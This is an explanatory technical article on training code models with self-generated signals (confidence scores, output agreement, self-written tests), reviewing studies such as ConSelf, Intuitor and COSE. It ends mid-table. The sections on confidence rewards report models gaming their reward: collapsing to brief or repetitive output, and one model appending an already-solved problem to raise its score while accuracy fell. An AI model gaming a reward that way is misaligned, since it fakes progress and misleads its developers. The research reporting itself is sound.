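# Self-generated training signals for code models and the risk of reinforcing their own errors

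## What a self-generated training signal is and why code models use one

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs, usually from a description in English. Developers first train it on large amounts of text and code, then train it further on programs that pass tests, which people normally write or check. A self-generated training signal removes the need for people in this step. It is a score, label or filter for training data that comes from the model's own outputs and isn't checked against a trusted answer. The signal might be the probability the model gave to a program, the number of the model's other programs that behave the same way, or whether the program passes tests the model also wrote. This makes training data cheap, but a mistake the model makes consistently can score as well as a correct program.

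The training runs as a loop. Developers start with a set of problems, and the model writes several programs for each one, which differ because its output is partly random. A rule scores the programs, and those with good scores become training data. Training on them makes the model more likely to write similar programs, and the updated model writes the next batch.

*Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (Zhang, Cheng and Hu, 2026) presents ConSelf, which carries out one pass of such a loop without being given correct outputs at any stage. For each problem, the model first writes a few observations, such as a key definition or a likely pitfall, and then several programs based on each observation, so that the samples vary more. ConSelf runs every program on the same test inputs and records the outputs. It drops problems on which the samples behave in too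 many different ways, and also those on which all samples behave identically, since these leave nothing to compare. From the remaining problems it builds pairs of a better and a worse program, judged by how the other samples behave, and trains the model towards the better ones.

### Why correct outputs are scarce

In software testing, an oracle is a trusted source of the correct output for a given input. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the need for one with a function called isLeapYear. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. Suppose a tester runs the function on 1900 and it returns false. To judge that result, the tester has to know whether 1900 was a leap year. The calendar rule is public, but for most real programs nobody knows the right output in advance, and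 working it out by hand takes time. This is the test oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) describes it as a bottleneck for automation, because without an automatic oracle a person has to decide whether the program behaved correctly.

Test inputs are far easier to get. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) enlarged the test suite of HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python problems. ChatGPT wrote a first batch of inputs for each problem, and a simple program then made more by changing them slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764. However, the expected outputs came from running each problem's existing reference solution, and a few of those solutions were wrong.

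*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning for code usually relies on unit tests curated by people or tests generated from a reference solution, and that the limited supply of both holds back further progress. A developer who has only problem statements and test inputs can still run as many programs as the compute budget allows. Self-generated signals are meant to turn the results of those runs into feedback for training.

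### What running a program can show

Suppose a model writes ten programs for the leap-year problem. Seven return true for any year divisible by 4, and three apply the full rule. Running all ten on the input 1900 can establish three separate facts.

1. The programs execute. None of them crashes or hangs. Checking this takes no knowledge of the problem, and it does weed out some bad code: ConSelf discards any program that fails to compile or hits an error on every test input.
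2. The programs return certain outputs. Seven return true and three return false. This also takes no knowledge of the problem, and it shows that the samples disagree.
3. The output is what the problem asked for. The three programs that return false are right. Only an oracle can establish this.

A self-generated signal replaces the third fact with some mixture of the first two and the model's own guesses. In this example, a majority vote would pick the wrong program. If the only inputs were 2000, 2023 and 2024, all ten programs would give the same answers, so the disagreement would not appear.

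Testers have long compared programs with one another when they had no expected output to check against. The comparison is most useful when the programs were developed independently. Mughal and Bilal rank three kinds of comparison by how defensible their verdicts are. They put comparison with a separately developed reference implementation first, comparison among existing implementations second, and agreement among programs from a single model last. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure error rates. The ranking is still reasonable, because programmers who have never met may make different mistakes, while ten samples from one model share all of its training.

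Even a real oracle checks a program only on the inputs that somebody tried, so "correct" in experiments of this kind means that the program passed the tests used. Liu and colleagues describe a program written by ChatGPT that should return the sorted common elements of two lists. It sorts the elements but then, in its last line, converts them to a set, which does not keep them in order. On the original HumanEval inputs the result happened to come out sorted, so the program passed.

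### How a signal changes the model

Three training methods recur in this literature, and each needs a different kind of label.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer pairs each problem with a chosen program and leaves out the rejected samples. Training then raises the probability, word by word, that the model writes the chosen program when given that problem. If the chosen leap-year program has the full rule, the model becomes more likely to write the full rule.

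Preference optimisation uses the rejected samples too. It works on preference pairs: two programs for one problem, one marked better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the common version, DPO, which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

Here y_w is the preferred program and y_l the rejected one. For any program y, ρ(y) is the probability the model in training gives y for this problem, divided by the probability given by a fixed copy of the model from before training. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method holds the model near the fixed copy. Each update raises the probability of the preferred program and lowers that of the rejected one. If the preferred program uses the full leap-year rule and the rejected one uses the divide-by-4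 rule, probability moves towards the full rule. Swapping the labels would move it just as readily towards the divide-by-4 rule, because the formula does not depend on whether the preferred program is correct.

Reinforcement learning replaces the pair with a numerical reward for every sample. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, the model writes a group of answers to one question and each answer receives a reward. The method then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

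$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes samples with a positive result more probable and samples with a negative result less probable. If an oracle gives 1 to the three correct programs in the earlier leap-year example and 0 to the other seven, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each correct program gets about +1.53 and each wrong one about −0.65. If the reward goes to the majority behaviour instead, the seven wrong programs get about +0.65 each and the three correct ones about −1.53. If all ten samples earn the same reward, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, which is why Fan and colleagues filter out problems whose samples nearly all pass or nearly all fail.

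### How researchers measure the result

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. With k equal to 1 it is the chance that a single sample is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model and HumanEval, estimate it by drawing n samples for a problem, counting the c samples that pass the tests, and computing

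$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which they then average over all problems. For the leap-year example n is 10 and c is 3, so pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 92%.

Chen and colleagues found that a version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt, but produced at least one passing program for 77.5% of them in 100 attempts. This gap is the main reason to think that a model could learn from its own samples. The samples often included a correct program, but it was hard to identify without the tests. When Chen and colleagues picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), a crude confidence signal, they solved 44.5% of the problems, which closes about a sixth of the gap.

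Most of the experiments on self-generated signals report results on some of these benchmarks:

- HumanEval+ is HumanEval with the enlarged test suite from Liu and colleagues, which cut the pass rates of the 26 models they tried by as much as 28.9%.
- MBPP+ does the same for MBPP, which *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes as 974 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers with three tests each; EvalPlus' *Benchmarks* puts the enlargement at 35 times.
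- LiveCodeBench, by Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, takes problems from programming contests and tags each with its release date, so that researchers can test a model only on problems newer than its training data.

None of the three is hard for the best current models. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) lists a top score of 90.52% as of September 2026, and the company has stopped running the benchmark on new releases. Research on self-generated signals tends to use much smaller open models, which can still improve on these problems. Fan and colleagues, for example, trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Gains at that size do not establish what the same signal would do for a frontier model on problems that nobody has solved yet.

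### Earlier self-training

Self-generated training signals are older than code models. In image classification, researchers often have a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones, so they may let the network label the rest and then train it on its own answers. These answers are called pseudo-labels, and training treats them as correct although nobody has checked them. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes how the network fits its own wrong labels, grows more confident in them and becomes harder to correct, which is called confirmation bias. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, plain pseudo-labelling with 4,000 true labels misclassified 11.4% of images. Training on blends of two images and their labels, known as mixup, reduced this to 7.16%. With only 500 true labels, mixup alone left the error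 at 32.1%, and Arazo and colleagues added a second remedy, a guaranteed minimum of truly labelled images in every training batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that the bias gets worse as true labels become fewer. A code model that trains only on its own signal is the extreme case, because it has no true labels to mix in.

Code offered a way around the problem for at least some tasks, because a computer can run it. In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) had models write their own programming puzzles. A puzzle is a short function that returns true for a valid answer. In one of theirs, the answer must be a number that gives 174,653 when 50,000 is added to it, and a solution is a program that produces such a number. The model wrote puzzles and made 128 attempts at each, and the researchers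 used a Python interpreter to filter out the attempts that failed. They then trained the model on a million of the puzzle-solution pairs that passed. For GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, pass@100 on 228 human-written puzzles rose from 7.5% to 20.6%. They also trained the same model on puzzles and solutions from the much stronger Codex, and pass@100 reached 38.2% with the interpreter's filter and 21.5% without it. Checking therefore mattered a great deal, although even unchecked data from a stronger model helped. The success does not carry over directly to ordinary programming problems, because a problem in English does not come with a function that checks the answer, as a puzzle does.

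### Confidence, agreement and self-written tests

For problems stated in English, researchers have tried three substitutes for the missing oracle, including confidence and agreement. Training on confidence favours programs the model gives high probability, or answers about which it shows little uncertainty, and doesn't require running any code. Training on agreement runs the sampled programs on shared test inputs and rewards those whose outputs match those of many others. Fan and colleagues warn that both methods can reinforce errors the model makes consistently, and can even make its performance collapse.

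Their own method belongs to the third family, in which the model also writes the tests, including the expected outputs. For the leap-year problem, it might write a test that requires isLeapYear(1900) to return false. All seven faulty programs would fail, and the three correct ones would pass. But the expected output is also a guess by the model. A model that gets the century rule wrong in seven programs out of ten may well get it wrong in the test too, in which case the seven faulty programs would pass and the three correct ones would fail.

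## Training on the model's own confidence

A language model writes a program one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. A confidence signal is a score based on these probabilities. Computing the score takes little extra compute because the model already produces most of the numbers it requires.

### How to compute confidence

Four scores come up repeatedly. In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in the program, V is the size of the model's vocabulary, p_t(j) is the probability of token j at step t, and y_t is the token the model wrote at that step.

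The sequence log-likelihood adds up the log-probabilities of the written tokens:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(y_t)$$

The log-likelihood is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more confidence. Researchers often divide it by the number of tokens, T, or flip the sign and call it the negative log-likelihood.

Mean token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability at each step. Low values mean confidence:

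$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_t(j)\,\log p_t(j)$$

Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every token has the same chance. High values mean confidence:

$$S = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\big(V\,p_t(j)\big)$$

The fourth score, called P(True), comes from a second prompt that contains the problem, the model's program and a question about whether the program is correct. P(True) is the probability that the model answers "true". In a variant, the model outputs its confidence as a number.

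Suppose the model is writing the leap-year function, has reached `return year`, and for simplicity has a vocabulary of only four tokens: `% 4`, `== 0`, `and`, and a line break. It writes `% 4`, `== 0`, and then the line break, so it leaves out the century rule. At each of the first two steps, it gives the token it writes a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. At the third step, it gives 0.70 to the line break, 0.28 to `and`, which would have started the century rule, and 0.01 to each of the others.

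| Token written | Log-probability | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| `% 4` | −0.03 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| `== 0` | −0.03 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| line break | −0.36 | 0.70 | 1.32 |
| Whole line | −0.42 (sum) | 0.34 (mean) | 1.82 (mean) |

The faulty line has a probability of 0.66. If the model had written `and` at the third step, the probability would have been 0.26, so log-likelihood is higher for the mistake. Entropy and self-certainty up to this point would be the same in both cases, because they depend on the probabilities and not on which token the model picked. If the model is then asked whether the finished program is correct and gives "true" a probability of 0.8, P(True) is 0.8, but that score comes from the same model that left out the century rule.

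### Filters, weights and rewards

The simplest use of a confidence score is as a filter, where the developer trains only on problems or programs that score above some threshold. The developer can also use the score to choose the better program in a preference pair. The score can serve as a loss weight, which changes how strongly the model learns from a training label without changing the label. In reinforcement learning, it can replace correctness as the reward.

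In GRPO, a group of samples with equal rewards provides no training signal, but when the reward is the model's confidence, scores almost never tie exactly. Ten wrong programs therefore still produce an update, which moves the model towards whichever of them had the highest confidence.

### How well confidence predicts correct code

Zhang and colleagues checked two of these scores on nearly 20,000 programming problems by correlating the model's uncertainty on each problem with the share of its programs that passed the dataset's tests. For a useful score, the correlation should be clearly negative. They also used each score to choose the problems for a training run, without changing the rest of their method, which compares program outputs. The last three columns give average pass@1 on four benchmarks.

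| Model | Correlation, negative log-likelihood | Correlation, token entropy | Before training | Problems chosen by log-likelihood | Problems chosen by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −0.353 | −0.364 | 71.56% | 72.85% | 72.90% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | −0.054 | −0.033 | 61.58% | 60.62% | 60.44% |
| CodeLlama-7B | +0.084 | +0.078 | 34.52% | 31.95% | 32.18% |

CodeLlama was slightly more confident on problems it failed than on those it solved. Training helped only the model whose confidence was meaningfully correlated with correctness, which was also the best of the three at coding. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that self-training may not help weak models, which have the most room to improve.

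These correlations compare one problem with another, but a reward has to compare programs for the same problem. A score could be good at one comparison and bad at the other. The Codex evidence is about programs for the same problem, where picking the most confident sample helped modestly.

Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, testing five estimators on three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. On HumanEval, mean token entropy correlated with correctness at −0.42, −0.23 and −0.22. The correlations for confidence that the models stated as a number were no larger than 0.33 in absolute value, and about 0.1 on two of the models. The best estimator reached 0.84 and 0.78 on two models and 0.30 on the third. They call it P(True), but they computed it as the share of samples that passed external tests, so it isn't a self-generated signal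 and its high correlation is expected.

They then tested using uncertainty to decide when a model should try again. They estimated uncertainty with a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its samples would disagree. When predicted uncertainty was above a threshold, the model rewrote the program with random sampling, making up to five attempts. This lowered pass@1 in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. The conference's abstract page (Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues) gives 11 of 12, but the paper's result tables contain only six combinations for this method. Rewriting until the program passed its tests raised pass@1 in all six, by 6 to 26 percentage points.

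The HumanEval part of this experiment used only 31 problems, so the drop of 3.23 points on two of the models is a single problem each. On 155 tasks from BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark built around real software libraries, the method hurt two models and helped one. The success of the test-based method is also partly built in, because Rakasi and colleagues describe no final scoring tests separate from the ones it used. Most importantly, they used the signal only while generating programs and did not train any model on it. Some of the damage came from replacing good first attempts with random ones, which need not happen in training, but the weak link between confidence and correctness would matter there too.

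Confidence did help in a smaller role. In *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models write code a line or so at a time and ran checks after each piece. When a check failed, the model went back and rewrote. If the error message did not show where the mistake was, the model went back to the statement it was least certain about. Most of the improvement came from the checks, and uncertainty added some more. Of the eight uncertainty scores, token entropy and negative log-likelihood did best overall.

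### Intuitor: self-certainty as the reward

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which runs GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward. In the main experiments, the model wrote seven answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and training favoured those with above-average self-certainty. A penalty kept the model close to its starting version. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO on the same problems with rewards based on the correct answers.

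They then tested the models on LiveCodeBench, although none of this training involved programming problems:

| Model | Before training | GRPO with correct maths answers | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0% | 5.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6% | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.0% | 29.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.8% | not reported | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.6% | 12.7% | 13.4% |
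| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 2.3% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

In one variant, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on code, writing 14 programs for each of 3,200 problems from the Codeforces programming contests over 50 training steps. It reached 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, the same as after training on mathematics. On CRUXEval-O, where the model has to predict what a Python function returns, its score rose from 23.6% to 41.1%, compared with 41.6% after training on mathematics.

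Zhao and colleagues read these gains as better reasoning. The models trained on self-certainty often wrote out a plan before the code, which the models trained on correct answers usually did not. But a good part of the gain may come from learning to give a usable answer at all. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced repetitive nonsense. In one worked example, the 3-billion-parameter model returned the unfilled answer template at steps 0, 10 and 20 and a correct program at step 40. The 7-billion-parameter model started far below the 3-billion one, which also suggests trouble with the format. Qwen3-14B, which started highest, gained nothing. The comparison also lacks a model trained on programming problems with real tests, so it can't show how close self-certainty comes to that kind of training for code.

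The code gains were also sensitive to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 8.1% on LiveCodeBench, below its score before training. It scored 9.0% with a very weak penalty and 15.3% with the chosen one. Its mathematics scores hardly changed across these settings, so a developer without a trusted code benchmark could not have noticed the difference.

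### Very short and repetitive output

Several other confidence rewards fail more directly because of their formulas. Sequence likelihood, for example, is a product of token probabilities, none of which can exceed 1, so each extra token can only lower it. This penalizes the correct leap-year rule, which is longer than the faulty one. If the correct rule needs 20 more tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.97, those tokens multiply its likelihood by 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54.

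Dividing by the number of tokens removes this bias but creates another, because the model can now raise its average log-probability by adding text that is easy to predict. The faulty line in the worked example has an average of −0.14. If the model followed it with 20 tokens of repeated comment, each with a probability of 0.99, the average would rise to −0.03 without improving the program. Entropy rewards have the same weakness, since the next token is very predictable once text starts repeating.

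Both failures occur in practice. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with five rewards. The probability reward led to overly brief answers, and two entropy-based rewards led to repetition. Zhao and colleagues had similar results. When they used raw log-probability as the reward, answers quickly became shorter and accuracy fell. Normalising the log-probability by length made answers too long. With an entropy reward, their smallest model eventually printed the same character whatever the prompt.

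Self-certainty held up better in both studies. When a model is nearly certain, entropy can barely fall further because it can't go below zero, but self-certainty keeps rising as unlikely tokens become even less likely. He et al. suggest that self-certainty is a less aggressive target than probability itself because it compares each step with a uniform distribution. But self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so padding can raise it too. When Zhao et al. scored answers with a fixed copy of the original model, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to append a second, already solved problem to its answers, and its reward rose while its accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current version of the model prevented this.

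That may only delay the decline. He and colleagues found that nearly every setting they tried eventually got worse, and even their most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues' main runs lasted 50 to 117 steps. A follow-up, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), asks whether raising average self-certainty can give lasting gains. It proposes a reward that compares answers at several ranked levels of certainty instead of using one average.

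### Confident answers with faulty reasoning

A confident answer can also be correct when the reasoning behind it is wrong. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer multiple-choice science questions several times each, and measured confidence in an answer as the share of samples that gave it. A stronger model then checked the reasoning. Even among high-confidence answers, the reasoning was correct much less often than the answer, so a method that rewards the whole response would also reward mistakes in the reasoning. Jang and colleagues point out that the same can happen with a trusted answer key, because it also covers only the final answer.

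Multiple-choice questions make lucky answers easy. A program has less room for luck, provided that it has to pass many tests.

As a remedy, Jang and colleagues applied P(True) to the reasoning as well as the answer. The model judged its reasoning either as a whole or one statement at a time, and the response with the higher combined score became the preferred response in a DPO pair. Responses that scored well had fewer reasoning errors. After training, accuracy on the science questions rose from 32.4% to 35.5%, compared with 33.7% for training on majority answers. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy reached 24.6%, slightly below the 25.1% from training on majority answers. The method also improved predictions of what Python functions return, but Jang and colleagues did not test it on writing programs.

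### COSE: confidence as a weight

Asking a model to judge its own work adds another source of error, since the judgement can be wrong too. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, tried to limit the damage by making the model learn less from judgements it was unsure about. In their method, COSE, one model plays four roles. It proposes questions, decides whether they are valid, solves them and judges the solutions. The judge's score is the solver's reward, and confidence sets the size of the update:

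$$w = \mathrm{clip}(v \cdot c_V \cdot c_J,\; 0.1,\; 1)$$

Here v is the validator's quality score for the question, c_V is the confidence of that validation, and c_J is the confidence of the judge's verdict. The clip keeps the weight between 0.1 and 1. Confidence is 1 minus the ratio of the mean token entropy to its maximum, log V. It measures certainty about the feedback and does not use the probabilities of the solution itself.

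Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about a tank that fills at 12 litres a minute and leaks 4. The solver left out the leak in its last step, and the judge gave the wrong answer a score of 0.55 with a confidence of only 0.31. The wrong answer got a weight of 0.1, so the model still learned from it, but much less than from a correct answer to another question that the judge scored with high confidence, which got a weight of 0.67.

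The gains on code were small. Wei and colleagues averaged pass@1 over HumanEval, MBPP and the enlarged versions of both. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, rose from 44.1% to 48.3%, and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters gained between 0.3 and 1.1 points. Absolute Zero, a method that gets its feedback by running Python, did better on two of the four models and worse on the other two.

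The weights seemed to matter. Without them, the smallest model reached only 45.1%, and Llama-3.2-3B fell from 54.0% before training to 50.4%. The choice of confidence formula mattered much less. Five formulas, including self-certainty, gave code scores within 0.6 points of one another on the smallest model.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the paper reports that the 0.6-billion-parameter model rose from 44% to 95% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which is implausible for a model of that size. The code scores, which come from running tests, are far more ordinary. Second, the confidence formula is less sensitive than the tank example suggests. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a judge that split its probability evenly between two tokens at every step would still have a confidence of 0.94. A confidence of 0.31 would mean that, on average, its uncertainty was equivalent to an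 even split among several thousand tokens.

Even when confidence weighting works as intended, it helps only if the model is unsure of its mistakes. A judge that shares the solver's misunderstanding can also be confident, and the update then keeps nearly its full strength. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated training on confidently wrong feedback may still reinforce errors.

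## Selecting programs by agreement in their outputs

An agreement signal is based only on what programs return, not on how confident the model was when it wrote them. The model writes several programs for one problem, and the developer runs them all on the same test inputs. The developer groups programs that return identical outputs on every input and treats the largest group as correct. They can then train on a program from that group, give it more weight, or reward every program in the group.

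The method relies on correct programs producing the same outputs and wrong programs producing different ones. Suppose three programs out of ten are correct and the other seven each fail differently. The correct programs are then the largest group, even though they are a minority. If four of the seven share a mistake, those four become the largest group and the method selects a wrong program.

Correct programs don't always produce the same output. Some problems accept several answers, such as any shortest route between two points, so correct programs can end up in different groups. Formatting can also split them, since 2 and 2.0 count as different answers if the developer compares outputs as text.

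### Choosing a program to submit

Two methods from 2022 used agreement to pick which program to submit, without training on the result. Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, introduced MBR-exec, short for execution-based minimum Bayes risk decoding. For each pair of programs it computes a loss over the set of test inputs T:

$$\ell(p_i, p_j) = \max_{t \in T} \mathbb{1}\,[\,p_i(t) \neq p_j(t)\,]$$

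The loss is 0 if the two programs return the same output on every input and 1 if they differ on any. MBR-exec adds up each program's losses against all the others and picks the program with the smallest total. A program that crashes counts as different from every other program, including others that crash, so programs can't be selected for crashing in the same way. Ties go to the program with the highest likelihood.

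On Spider, a benchmark where the model has to turn English questions into database queries, a single sample from Codex was right 48.5% of the time. MBR-exec ran each of 25 samples once and then chose one, which was right 63.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues also tried picking the program with the highest average log-probability, but that method got worse as the number of samples grew because it favoured programs with needless repetition.

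*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system for programming contests that wrote up to a million programs per problem but could submit only ten. It first removed the programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement, about 99% of the total. Thousands could still remain, and many were the same solution written differently. A separately trained model therefore wrote new test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the remaining programs by their outputs and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. With 100,000 samples per problem, this grouping raised the share of problems that a 1-billion-parameter model solved from 21.5% to 24.1%, but it made no real difference with 1,000 samples.

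A wrong majority does little harm when ten submissions are allowed, because a program from the second-largest group is also submitted. Training usually lacks this protection because it needs a single choice.

### Ten programs for the median

Suppose a problem asks for the median of a list, which is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The model writes ten programs. Six return the upper of the two middle values on even-length lists, three are correct, and one averages correctly but doesn't sort the list first.

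| Programs | [1,2,3] | [3,1,2] | [1,2,3,4] | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 that return the upper middle value | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 3 that are correct | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.77 |
| 1 that does not sort | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.50 |

The groups have six, three and one members. The last column is the score ConSelf uses, which is the share of programs that return the same output for each input, averaged over the inputs. For the six programs with the upper-middle mistake, this is (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.83.

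ConSelf also measures how widely the programs are spread over the groups. Zhang and colleagues call this measure code semantic entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{j} \frac{|B_j|}{K}\,\log\frac{|B_j|}{K}$$

Here K is the number of programs, excluding any that crashed on every input, and |B_j| is the size of group j. In the example, H is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten programs behaved identically and 2.30 if they all behaved differently.

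The wrong rule wins however the developer counts the votes. MBR-exec selects the program with the lowest total loss, and each wrong program has a total loss of 4, compared with 7 for each correct one and 9 for the unsorted one. A separate vote on each input gives the outputs 2, 2 and 3, and the 3 is wrong.

To build preference pairs, ConSelf takes the program with the highest agreement score as the winner and pairs it with up to three lower-scoring programs, giving priority to low scores. Here the winner would be a program with the upper-middle mistake, and it would be paired with the unsorted program and two of the correct ones. The pair with the unsorted program would move the model towards sorting but also make the averaging step less likely. The pairs with the correct programs would move the model away from the right rule.

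The choice of inputs also affects the vote. As in the leap-year example, the inputs have to include one that exposes the mistake, here [1,2,3,4]. But adding more even-length lists increases the wrong programs' lead in agreement score, from about 0.07 to 0.10 when [5,6,7,8] is the fourth input.

### ConSelf: training where the samples partly agree

If a model's programs are spread over many groups, the largest group is small and probably not much better than the rest. ConSelf therefore uses entropy, which rises as the programs spread out, to decide which problems to train on. Zhang and colleagues took 19,764 problems from TACO, a large collection of programming problems, and discarded the reference solutions and expected outputs. They had the model write 15 programs for each problem, rescaled the entropies to run from 0 to 1 across the dataset, and kept only problems with entropy above 0 and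 below a threshold. The threshold was 0.55 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 0.3 for CodeLlama-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

Entropy over outputs predicted success much better than the confidence scores. Its correlation with the share of programs that passed the real tests was −0.72 for Qwen2.5-Coder, −0.71 for DeepSeek-Coder and −0.33 for CodeLlama. The strongest correlation for any confidence score was −0.36, on Qwen2.5-Coder. On CodeLlama, the crash rate predicted success slightly better than entropy, at −0.34, probably because a weaker model writes more code that doesn't run.

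ConSelf then multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by the winner's agreement score, so a winner that agrees with most of the other programs changes the model more than one that agrees with fewer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the filter and the weighting separately. They also trained some models with neither, and others with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the winning programs from all problems. The table gives average pass@1 over HumanEval, MBPP, their enlarged versions and LiveCodeBench.

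| | CodeLlama-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.52% | 61.58% | 71.56% |
| ConSelf | 35.66% | 63.26% | 74.39% |
| Filter only | 34.75% | 62.23% | 73.58% |
| Weighting only | 33.89% | 61.02% | 72.25% |
| DPO with neither | 33.73% | 60.13% | 71.78% |
| Fine-tuning on all winners | 32.18% | 57.94% | 69.95% |

ConSelf improved the three models by 2.7 to 4.0% relative to their starting scores, or 1.1 to 2.8 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the winners from all problems lowered scores by 2.3 to 6.8%. Most of the difference came from the filter. The filter alone improved all three models, while weighting without the filter left two of them below their starting scores.

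The training data explains why. Zhang and colleagues checked the DeepSeek-Coder pairs against real tests and counted those with a correct winner and a wrong loser. Only about 15% of pairs qualified with the loosest threshold. The strictest threshold raised this to over 60% but left fewer good pairs in total, and the model improved less. A threshold of 0.3 worked best, with ConSelf training on 6,372 pairs, compared with 46,734 for unfiltered DPO.

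Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds for their main results using TACO's official test set as validation data. Measuring accuracy on that set requires trusted outputs, so the choice of threshold depended on outside answers even though the training labels did not. A developer with no trusted outputs would have to guess the threshold, and a bad guess could remove most of the gain.

Scores on harder problems improved very little. On the hardest part of LiveCodeBench, CodeLlama stayed at 0.27%, DeepSeek-Coder rose from 0.72% to 0.90%, and Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 2.97% to 3.33%.

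The entropy would be zero if all ten median programs were correct, but also if all ten returned the upper middle value. ConSelf drops the problem in both cases. Dropping it loses nothing when the model has mastered the problem, but leaves the mistake in place when the model fails consistently.

Problems with entropy just above zero are riskier. Suppose nine of the ten median programs returned the upper middle value and only one was correct. The entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0.33, and the rescaled value from 0.39 to 0.14 if the dataset's entropies ran from 0 to the maximum for ten programs. A threshold of 0.3 would drop the original example but keep this one, where the model is wrong more often. The winner's weight would also rise from 0.83 to 0.97. Low entropy is a good sign on average, as the correlations show, but when the model repeats a mistake, both the filter and the weighting favour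 that mistake.

### PFPO: majority outputs as test answers

Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, turned the vote into a set of tests. In their method, PFPO, the most common output for each input becomes the expected output of a pseudo-test, and a program's score is the share of pseudo-tests it passes. The preferred program in a preference pair must reach a minimum score and outscore the rejected one by more than a set margin.

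For the median problem, the six wrong programs would pass all three pseudo-tests, the correct ones two, and the unsorted program just one. A margin of 0.4 would exclude the pairs in which a wrong program ranks above a correct one, because their pass rates differ by only a third, and would keep the pairs against the unsorted program. But the margin only helps when a bug affects few of the inputs. If most of the lists had an even length, the wrong programs would outscore the correct ones by more than 0.4.

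Jiao and colleagues first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on GPT-4o's solutions to problems from APPS, a set of programming exercises and contest problems, keeping only solutions that passed the real tests. GPT-4o and another large model also wrote the test inputs. After that, the model trained for three rounds on labels that came from its own programs, and the second and third rounds added new problems.

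| Model | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
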